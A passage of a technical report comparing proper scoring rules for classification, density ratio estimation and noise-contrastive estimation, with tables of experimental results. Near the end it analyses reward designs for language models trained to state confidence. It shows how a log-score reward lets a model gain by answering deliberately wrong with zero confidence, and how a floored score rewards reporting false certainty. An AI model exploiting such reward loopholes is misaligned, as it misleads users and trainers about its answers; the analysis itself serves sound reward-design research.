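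The second experiment compared several members of the family. The noise was a kernel density estimate of the training data, so noise samples resembled blurred digits. Zach trained two small networks for 100 epochs, one with a single hidden layer of 128 units and the other with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 256 units. The metric was the average log-likelihood of an image given its code, where higher means a better reconstruction.

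| Objective | First network, data | First network, noise | Second network, data | Second network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 766 | −1138 | 756 | −919 |
| Variational autoencoder | 765 | −1609 | 769 | −1373 |
| α = 1/256, β = 0 | 749 | −1665 | 774 | −1402 |
| α = 1/64, β = 0 | 698 | −1863 | 748 | −1520 |
| α = 1/16, β = 0 | 753 | −1818 | 777 | −1463 |
| α = 0, β = 1 | 736 | −1656 | 775 | −1372 |

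In the first network, moving from the ordinary to the variational autoencoder widened the gap between data and noise from 1,904 to 2,374, and raising α to 1/16 widened it to 2,571. In the second network, the gap fell from 2,268 at α = 1/64 to 2,240 at α = 1/16, although Zach concludes that it generally grows with α. The robustified objective behaved much like the variational autoencoder in both networks.

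The effect of α looks smaller when measured as pixel error. For a normal distribution with the decoder's fixed standard deviation of 1/8, the first network's noise scores of −1609 and −1818 correspond to typical pixel errors of about 0.317 and 0.330. On data, the typical error rose from 0.076 to 0.079. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel, so even a network that removed it perfectly would have had an error of 0.25 by this measure.

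These are toy experiments, with one result per setting and no estimate of the variation between training runs. None of them measures how well the networks detect unusual inputs, which Zach leaves to future work. They also cover little of the family, since no run had both α and β above 0, and the largest α was 1/16, so the linear-ratio rule was not tested. The decoders were normalised, so the experiments do not test unnormalised latent-variable models, where the method is most useful.

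### Large ratios and unstable training

Every rule that passes the test is sensitive to large ratios at noise samples, because its penalty there grows at least linearly with the ratio. Under the logarithmic rule, by contrast, raising the log-ratio by 1 lowers the noise score by less than 1. At a noise sample with a ratio of 1,000, the logarithmic score is −6.9, the log-ratio score is −1,000 and the linear-ratio score is −500,000.

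The problem is worst when the data have heavier tails than the noise, so extreme values are more common in the data. Pihlaja and colleagues simulated this case without latent variables. The data were mixtures of four independent heavy-tailed signals, the noise was normal with the same covariance, and the model had 17 unknown parameters. Under the logarithmic rule, the mean squared error fell in inverse proportion to the number of data points. The log-ratio rule has an infinite asymptotic error here, although its estimates were still reasonable at the sample sizes tested. The optimisation did not converge under the linear-ratio rule.

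Ryu and colleagues' finite-sample bounds also depend on the range of the ratios. They apply to exponential families, in which the log-density is linear in the parameters apart from the normalising constant. If all the model's ratios lie between 1/K and K and the other quantities are fixed, the number of noise samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows as K⁴ for the log-ratio rule and roughly as K² for the logarithmic rule. These are upper bounds, so fewer samples may be enough.

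Latent variables make large ratios more likely, because the weighted ratios ρ vary with z as well as x. Noise with heavier tails than the model helps to limit r, but ρ can still be very large if q0 gives too little probability to a plausible latent value.

Zach slows the growth of large powers of r by clipping the exponential function used to compute them. When the exponent u is above a threshold T, the code replaces e^u with the line e^T(u − T + 1), which has the same value and slope at T. With T = 10, the clipped value at u = 20 is about 242,000 instead of 485 million.

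Clipping also changes the scoring rule. For the log-ratio noise score, −r, clipping takes effect at r = e¹⁰ (about 22,000). Above that, the score follows a multiple of −log r, which is convex, so the lower bound is no longer guaranteed if any weighted ratio exceeds 22,000. The optimum is still correct wherever the true ratio is below the threshold, but where the true ratio is above it, the clipped objective keeps rising as the predicted ratio grows.

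### Weak gradients at the start of training

Raising α causes the opposite problem at small ratios. When β = 0, each sample's gradient is the log-ratio gradient multiplied by r^α. *A Unified Framework for Multi-distribution Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) derives this reweighting and presents it as an advantage when outliers tend to have ratios below 1, because it reduces their influence on the fit.

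At the start of training, however, a model may give every data point a tiny ratio. For images with hundreds of pixels, a log-ratio of −1,000 is quite possible. With α = 1/16, the factor r^α is then e^(−62.5), or about 7 × 10⁻²⁸, so the data have practically no effect on the parameters.

To avoid this, Zach trained the models with α above 0 on a mixture of 90% of the chosen objective and 10% of the log-ratio objective. The mixture still passes the test because of the cone property. Its gradient from a data point is the log-ratio gradient multiplied by 0.9 r^α + 0.1, so it never falls below a tenth of the log-ratio gradient. For α = 1/16, the log-ratio part contributes more than half of the gradient when log r is below about −35. The results reported for positive α are for these mixtures.

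A positive β also weakens the gradient at small ratios. With α = 0 and β = 1, the factor is r/(1+r), which is close to r when r is small. A small factor protects the model from outliers, but it also prevents the model from learning from data it does not yet fit.

### Unequal penalties

The rules in the family penalise too much density on noise far more than too little density on data. The next table shows how much the score falls when the ratio should be 1 but the model predicts 100 at a noise sample or 0.01 at a data point.

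| Rule | Ratio 100 at a noise sample | Ratio 0.01 at a data point |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Log-ratio | 99 | 4.6 |
| α = ½, β = 0 | 666 | 1.8 |
| Linear-ratio | 4,999.5 | 0.99 |

This asymmetry suits applications where the noise represents inputs the model should reject. In ordinary density estimation, the noise is only a tool, and a model that cannot match the data exactly may fit the data less accurately to avoid large penalties on a few noise samples.

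### Later use of the family

No published study since 2023 appears to have used or tested the two-parameter family on models with latent variables, but the members with β = 0 have been used to train language models on human preferences. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one of which people preferred. Kim and colleagues treat the model's odds that the rejected answer is the better one as a density ratio R, and fit it with various Bregman divergences. The logarithmic rule gives direct preference optimisation, a standard method. In their experiments, other members of their framework improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers compared with that method, and a rescaled power divergence gave the best combination of the two. *BSO* (2026), which treats safety training as density ratio matching, describes the same divergence as interpolating between KLIEP and LSIF.

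These results provide little evidence about the family's value for latent-variable models. The score for each preference pair is f1(1/R) + f0(R), because the pair is used once as data and once, with the answers swapped, as noise. Swapping the answers' labels leaves this score unchanged, so the objective amounts to a symmetric rule even if f1 and f0 come from an asymmetric one. No symmetric rule passes the concavity test. Kim and colleagues do not need a rule that passes, because a language model computes the probability of an answer without summing over latent variables.

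## Choosing a rule

Strictly proper rules share an ideal solution, but they can give different predictions when the model is restricted, the data are limited or training does not reach the global optimum. The choice of rule depends on which errors are likely to remain and how serious they will be.

### Tailoring the weight to a threshold

If a clinic will only use a model with a threshold of 0.3, errors that leave a prediction on the correct side of 0.3 don't affect its decisions. Buja and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating the weight function w near the threshold, using their Beta family of weights, μ^(α−1) (1−μ)^(β−1), with α/(α+β) equal to the threshold. As α and β grow in that proportion, the weight narrows to a spike at the threshold. With α = 6 and β = 14, most of the weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

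Their first illustration is an artificial example by Hand and Vinciotti. The inputs are points in a square, and η(x) is the point's angle above the horizontal axis divided by 90°. The true boundary for any threshold is a straight line from the corner at the origin, at 27° for a threshold of 0.3 and at 45° for 0.5. A fitted linear logistic model always has parallel boundaries for different thresholds. When it is fitted to 4,000 points with the logarithmic rule, its 0.3 boundary is almost parallel to the 45° line. When it is fitted with a weight concentrated near 0.3, that boundary is close to the correct one.

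The second example uses medical records of 724 Pima Indians, some of whom had diabetes. Buja and colleagues split the data at random 400 times, fitted a linear model with the logarithmic rule on half of the splits and with a rule tailored to 0.9 on the other half, and compared the costs of the resulting decisions. The tailored rule did significantly better at a threshold of 0.95, and the improvement at 0.9 was borderline. At 0.5 it did slightly worse. (The paper gives three different pairs of exponents for this experiment, but all three centre the weight on 0.9.)

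Tailoring helps most when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, like the earlier model that had to predict t and 2t. Buja and colleagues expect little benefit for flexible models. Tailoring makes training harder. With a logit link, a Beta rule is concave in the raw output only if α and β both lie between −1 and 0, but its weight has a peak only if both are above 1. Tailoring can also increase the variance of the fitted parameters. Buja and colleagues argue that this is less of a danger if the model's predictions err toward the threshold, and that shrinking all the coefficients except the intercept encourages such errors.

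### Tailoring the weight to a formula

Sometimes the estimated probabilities are used in a further calculation. Suppose doctors chose which patients to treat, and a researcher wants to know the treatment's average effect. Inverse probability weighting divides each treated patient's outcome by the estimated probability that such a patient is treated, and each untreated patient's outcome by the estimated probability that such a patient is not treated. If a treated patient's true probability of treatment is 0.02, the weight should be 50. An estimate of 0.01 doubles it to 100, while estimating 0.49 instead of 0.5 changes the weight only from 2 to 2.04.

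*Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks*, published in June 2026, derives a rule for this calculation. It bounds the mean squared error of the estimated effect by a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence between true and estimated probabilities. It then chooses the proper rule whose weight equals the curvature of that divergence:

w(μ) = 2/μ² + 2/(1−μ)² + 2/μ³ + 2/(1−μ)³.

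The squared terms come from the bias of the estimated effect and the cubed terms from its variance. This rule weights a small error at a probability of 0.01 about 42,000 times as heavily as an equal error at 0.5, compared with about 25 times for the logarithmic rule.

With a logit link, the gradient for a prediction μ near 0 can grow as 1/μ², which makes training unstable. The paper instead uses the canonical link, which keeps the gradient bounded but requires solving a fourth-degree equation to turn the raw output into a probability.

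The main test used data from a 2017 causal inference competition, with 4,802 observations (real patient records or similar) and 58 input variables. Treatments and outcomes were assigned in 32 simulated ways, so the true effect was known. With three estimators of the effect, this gave 96 comparisons for each model. Replacing the logarithmic rule with the tailored one reduced the error in 95 comparisons for a neural network and 62 for gradient boosting. The error fell more when many true probabilities were close to 0 or 1, as expected from the theory.

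These results suggest that even flexible models can benefit from tailoring, since they also make errors when data is limited. But the comparison changes the rule and the link together, so it does not show how much each contributes. The derivation also matches the curvature only for small errors. The rule's reward for a correct label grows without limit as the prediction approaches certainty, so a flexible model may have no finite optimum on a sample. For the same reason, no choice of constants can give perfect predictions zero loss under this rule, contrary to the paper's statement.

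### Favouring large density ratios

None of the rules described so far has a ratio weight v(r) that increases with r, so none of them favours large ratios. Zellinger proposes rules with an increasing v. One has v(r) = e^(2r), which gives

f1(r) = ½ e^(2r) and f0(r) = −¼ (2r−1) e^(2r).

Others have v(r) = r^k, where k = 0 is the linear-ratio rule. (Zellinger's text gives the exponent as 2k, but the losses that follow it correspond to k.)

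Large density ratios matter when a model is trained on one population and used on another. To correct for the difference, each training example can be weighted by its density in the new population divided by its density in the old one, so the examples with the largest ratios count most. In a small regression example, weights from the exponential rule gave a squared error below 0.040 on the new population, compared with more than 0.067 for weights from the logarithmic rule. On the old population, the exponential rule did slightly worse, with 0.798 against 0.778.

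Zellinger also compared the rules for choosing the settings of neural networks that must adapt to new data. The experiment covered 11 adaptation methods, two ways of using the weights to choose or combine models, and 22 adaptation tasks with product reviews, motion-sensor readings and images. Zellinger trained 9,174 networks for the resulting 484 selection problems. The exponential rule was best or tied for best in 56% of them, compared with 23% for the linear-ratio rule, 17% for boosting and 13% for the logarithmic rule.

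The margins were small, however. The next table gives the average accuracy of the final models.

| Data and selection method | Exponential | Linear-ratio | Logarithmic | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, choosing one model | 0.776 | 0.774 | 0.773 | 0.773 |
| Reviews, combining models | 0.789 | 0.781 | 0.774 | 0.766 |
| Sensors, choosing one model | 0.745 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Sensors, combining models | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.713 | 0.709 |
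| Images, choosing one model | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Images, combining models | 0.522 | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.519 |

The exponential rule beats the runner-up by at most 0.8 percentage points. Each figure comes from three random initialisations, and the standard deviation is typically between one and five points. The evidence favours the exponential rule for combining models of product reviews and shows little difference elsewhere. Zellinger notes that nobody yet knows how much data these rules need.

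An increasing v makes the data score f1 convex, which rules out double concavity. In the earlier example, with weighted ratios of 0.5 and 3.5 and a true average of 2, the exact data score under the exponential rule is 27.3. The average of the two scores is 274.8, about ten times as high, so it is not a lower bound. For a model with latent variables, the constant weight of the linear-ratio rule emphasizes large ratios as much as the bound allows.

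### From a small regret to a small error

When nobody knows how the probabilities will be used, one can ask what a good score guarantees about them. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2025) proves that a small enough regret guarantees predictions close to η if and only if the rule is strictly proper.

The guarantee also has a proven limit. For a broad class of strictly proper rules, the largest error possible at a given regret cannot shrink faster than the square root of the regret. Reducing the regret by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the largest possible error by a factor of at most 10.

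A small error δ gives a regret of about ½ w(η) δ², so a faster rate would require an infinite weight. But w is the slope of G', and G' is finite inside the interval, so w can be infinite only on a negligible set of probabilities.

If the regret at some input is 0.0001, the error in the predicted probability is exactly 0.01 under the quadratic rule and at most about 0.007 under the logarithmic rule. Some other strictly proper rules allow much larger errors. For example, under the rule with weight w(μ) = (μ−½)², which vanishes at 1/2, a prediction of 0.64 for an event with probability 0.5 has a regret of only about 0.0001. If a rule's weight stays above some positive number everywhere, as it does for all six rules in this report, the error is at most a constant times the square root of the regret.

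The rate is therefore a reason to avoid weights that vanish, but it does not help choose among the familiar rules. Their constants differ, but this does not help either, because rescaling a rule changes its constant.

### The case for the logarithmic rule as a default

*On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* gives a stronger argument for one particular rule. Consider any smooth proper rule whose loss is convex in the predicted probability. Its regret is at most a constant times the logarithmic regret, and any constant above ½ w(½) will do. For the quadratic rule, this gives

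(μ−η)² ≤ logarithmic regret.

A small logarithmic regret therefore implies a small regret under every rule of this kind, so a practitioner who achieves it does not have to decide which rule matters.

The guarantee does not cover every rule. The mixture of thresholds shows that the logarithmic regret controls another rule's regret, up to a constant, exactly when w(μ) μ(1−μ) is bounded. For the boosting rule, this product grows without limit near 0 and 1, so no constant works, although the paper lists a constant of 2. For an event with probability 1/2, a prediction of 0.0001 has about 12.5 times as much boosting regret as logarithmic regret, and a prediction of 0.000001 has about 80 times as much. The guarantee also excludes the log-ratio and linear-ratio rules and the rule tailored to inverse probability weighting. Someone who needs accuracy at extreme probabilities or large ratios therefore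 cannot rely on it.

Training a restricted model directly on the rule that matters may give much lower regret under that rule than fitting it with the logarithmic score. An upper bound on the logarithmic fit's regret therefore does not show that this fit is the best available.

Simulations in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) support both points. The paper considers users whose thresholds follow one of several possible distributions, and measures regret under the least favourable one. The logarithmic rule did best when the model could express the true probabilities. When the model could not, a rule designed to protect against every distribution in the set had lower worst-case regret than the logarithmic rule, but a worse logarithmic score. A simpler rule, based on the average of the distributions, did about as well. The study tested only linear models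 on two artificial data sources.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues for the logarithmic rule by modeling a learner that weighs a better score against the resources needed to acquire information. The logarithmic weight is at least 4 everywhere and the quadratic weight is 2, so the logarithmic rule rewards extra information more. Under the paper's assumptions, it leads to predictions that are at least as valuable for any later decision as those from the quadratic rule.

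But this conclusion depends on the scale of the two rules, as the paper acknowledges. Tripling the quadratic score raises its weight to 6, which exceeds the logarithmic weight for probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79, so neither rule has the larger weight at every probability. In practice, the strength of regularisation has a similar effect, so a fair comparison requires tuning it separately for each rule.

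### Sampling error in noise-contrastive estimation

With a limited sample, the fitted density differs from the true one by a random amount, even when the model contains the true density. For large samples, the variance of a fitted parameter is approximately a constant divided by the number of data points n. Uehara, Matsuda and Komaki (2018), in *Analysis of Noise Contrastive Estimation from the Perspective of Asymptotic Variance*, work out how the constant depends on the scoring rule.

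The calculation is short if only the normalising constant Z is unknown. Write h(r) = r v(r). With as many noise samples as data points, the variance of the estimate of log Z is approximately 1/n times

E_data[ (1+r) h(r)² ] / ( E_data[ h(r) ] )² − 2.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance is smallest when h(r) is proportional to 1/(1+r), which gives the logarithmic rule. Uehara and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of parameters. The logarithmic rule has the lowest variance for any noise distribution, provided the model contains the data density.

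The earlier example had two values, A and B, with φ(A) = 3 and φ(B) = 1, and each had probability 1/2 under the noise distribution. The true ratios are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B.

| Rule | h(r) = r v(r) | n × variance of log Z | Typical error in Z, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1/(1+r) | 0.143 | 1.2% |
| Boosting | ½ r^(−1/2) | 0.144 | 1.2% |
| Quadratic | 2r/(1+r)³ | 0.146 | 1.2% |
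| Spherical | r(1+r²)^(−3/2) | 0.157 | 1.3% |
| Log-ratio | 1 | 0.250 | 1.6% |
| Linear-ratio | r | 0.760 | 2.8% |

The symmetric rules hardly differ here, but the two rules with double concavity do worse, because a concave noise score requires a nondecreasing h and the variance is lowest when h decreases. If h is nondecreasing, the numerator of the formula is at least E_data[1+r] times the square of E_data[h], since the average of a product of two nondecreasing functions is at least the product of their averages. A constant h attains this minimum. For estimating Z alone, the log-ratio rule therefore has the lowest variance of all the rules that pass the concavity test.

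More noise narrows the gap between the two rules. With ν noise samples per data point, the best h is proportional to 1/(ν+r), which again gives the logarithmic rule if the class frequencies are included correctly. As ν grows, this h becomes nearly constant, so the logarithmic rule approaches the log-ratio rule. In the example, ten noise samples per data point reduce the figures to 0.0233 for the logarithmic rule and 0.0250 for the log-ratio rule.

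Uehara and colleagues tested the ranking on a three-dimensional normal distribution cut off below 0.3 in each coordinate, with an unknown precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix). They used 1,000 to 8,000 samples and repeated each simulation 100 times. The logarithmic rule had the smallest error, followed by the log-ratio rule. The linear-ratio rule's error was too large to fit on the plot.

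Uehara and colleagues also found that they could reduce the variance without changing the rule by replacing the known parameters of the noise distribution with estimates from the noise sample. With this correction, the log-ratio rule can match the variance of maximum likelihood, but only if the noise family has the same form as the model. Such noise is rarely available, so they recommend combining the correction with the logarithmic rule.

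These results assume that the model's ratio can be computed exactly and that the model contains the data density, so they do not settle which rule to choose for models with latent variables.

### Outliers and confident errors

Under the logarithmic rule, an example labelled 1 with a predicted probability of 0.0001 scores −9.2, and the score has no lower limit. A few mislabelled examples can therefore have a large effect on the fit. Under the quadratic rule, no example can score below −1.

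The same bound makes the quadratic rule insensitive to differences between small probabilities. If an event has a probability of 1% and the model predicts 0.1%, the quadratic regret is 0.00008, while the logarithmic regret is 0.014. The logarithmic rule is better for an insurer who needs to distinguish these two risks.

Limiting the logarithmic score can make it improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, analyses a logarithmic reward that replaces any probability below 0.001 with 0.001 when that outcome occurs. A forecaster who is 99.95% sure then gets a higher expected score by reporting 100%, because the penalty for being wrong is the same and the reward for being right is higher. With this floor, reporting certainty has a higher expected score than reporting honestly whenever the forecaster gives the less likely outcome a probability below about 0.27%.

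A safer method is to clip the prediction itself to between 0.001 and 0.999 and score both outcomes with the clipped value. The weight function is then the logarithmic weight inside that range and zero outside it, so the rule is still proper. All predictions above 0.999 receive the same score, but none has a better expected score than the true probability.

A related problem in fitting densities is that an unusual data point can have a very small ratio. Uehara and colleagues call an estimator robust if a small contamination of the data has a bounded effect on it. Besides conditions on the model and the noise, their criterion requires v to stay bounded as r approaches zero. The linear-ratio rule and Zach's rules with a positive β meet this requirement. The logarithmic and log-ratio rules do not, because their weights grow as 1/r, so the rule that is most efficient on clean data is not the most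 robust to contamination.

### Rewarding answers together with confidence

Boundedness matters for a different reason when a model chooses what it will predict. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train language models by reinforcement learning to answer a question and state their confidence in the answer. Rewarding correct answers alone encourages confident guessing. They therefore add a quadratic score, so that the reward is

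(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (confidence − (1 if correct, otherwise 0))².

For an answer that is correct with probability p, the best confidence is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1−p) = p². This reward increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

The logarithmic rule breaks the second property. With an honest confidence, the expected reward is p + p log p + (1−p) log(1−p). An answer with an even chance of being correct earns −0.193 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

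Suppose the reward is λ for a correct answer, plus any proper score. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is λp + G(p), with slope λ + S1(p) − S0(p). A more probable answer therefore always earns a higher expected reward if λ exceeds the largest value of S0(p) − S1(p). Such a λ exists for every bounded rule, and λ = 1 is enough for the quadratic rule. No λ is large enough for the logarithmic rule, because the difference grows without limit as p approaches zero. A larger λ does shrink the range of p in which a deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward. With λ = 5, this happens only if the best answer has less than about a 1.8% chance of being correct.

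*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing the rewards for right and wrong answers at each confidence. It finds that the quadratic score is also unsafe without a reward for correctness, because a wrong answer earns more than a right one at any confidence below 0.5. Adding k times the quadratic score to the correctness reward is safe at every confidence for k up to 1, but for k = 2 it is safe only at confidences above 0.25.

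Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. After training with this reward on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% after training on correctness alone. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, so the model was still substantially miscalibrated on unfamiliar material.

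This comparison shows that adding a proper score helps, but it doesn't show that the quadratic rule is better than other proper rules. A second experiment is more relevant to the choice of rule. Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. The calibration error was 0.07 with the logarithmic rule and 0.09 with the quadratic rule. On the other question sets, the errors were 0.24 and 0.33, respectively. The logarithmic rule therefore did at least as well when the classifier could not influence the answers, which fits the theory.

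A designer who wants a bounded reward has options besides the quadratic score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives rewards by averaging over users with different risk thresholds, much like the mixture that generates every proper rule. If all thresholds are equally common, the result is the correctness reward plus the quadratic score. Another distribution of thresholds gives a truncated logarithmic reward that ranges from −1 to 1.

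### Rules for common situations

The rules in the next table are starting points, and a comparison on held-out data should use the measure that matters in the application.

| Situation | Suitable rule | Reason | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classification, later use unknown | Logarithmic, with a logit link | Concave in the logit; a small regret also limits the regret under many other rules | Confident errors can dominate the fit |
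| Occasional wrong labels or extreme errors | Quadratic | No example can score below −1 | Insensitive to differences between very small probabilities |
| Skewed costs with a known threshold, simple model | Beta weight centred on the threshold | Uses the model's limited flexibility where decisions change | Not concave in the logit; less accurate elsewhere |
| Inverse probability weighting | Weight that grows as 1/μ³ near 0 and 1/(1−μ)³ near 1 | Matches the effect of small errors on the final estimate | Needs a special link |
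| Ratio estimation or NCE without latent variables | Logarithmic | Lowest variance in large samples if the model is correct | Gives little weight to absolute errors at large ratios |
| Ratio estimation where large ratios matter most | Linear-ratio, or a rule with increasing v | Puts more weight on errors at large ratios | Very sensitive to large ratios at noise samples |
| Latent variables that must be summed out | Log-ratio | Concave in both the ratio and the logit | Higher variance than the logarithmic rule when the sum is tractable |
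| Latent variables and outliers in the data | Zach's rule with α = 0 and β = 1 | Limits the penalty for a badly modelled data point | Weak gradients early in training |
| Language model rewarded for answers and confidence | Correctness plus the quadratic score | Rewards both the best answer and honest confidence | Weak incentive to distinguish very small probabilities |
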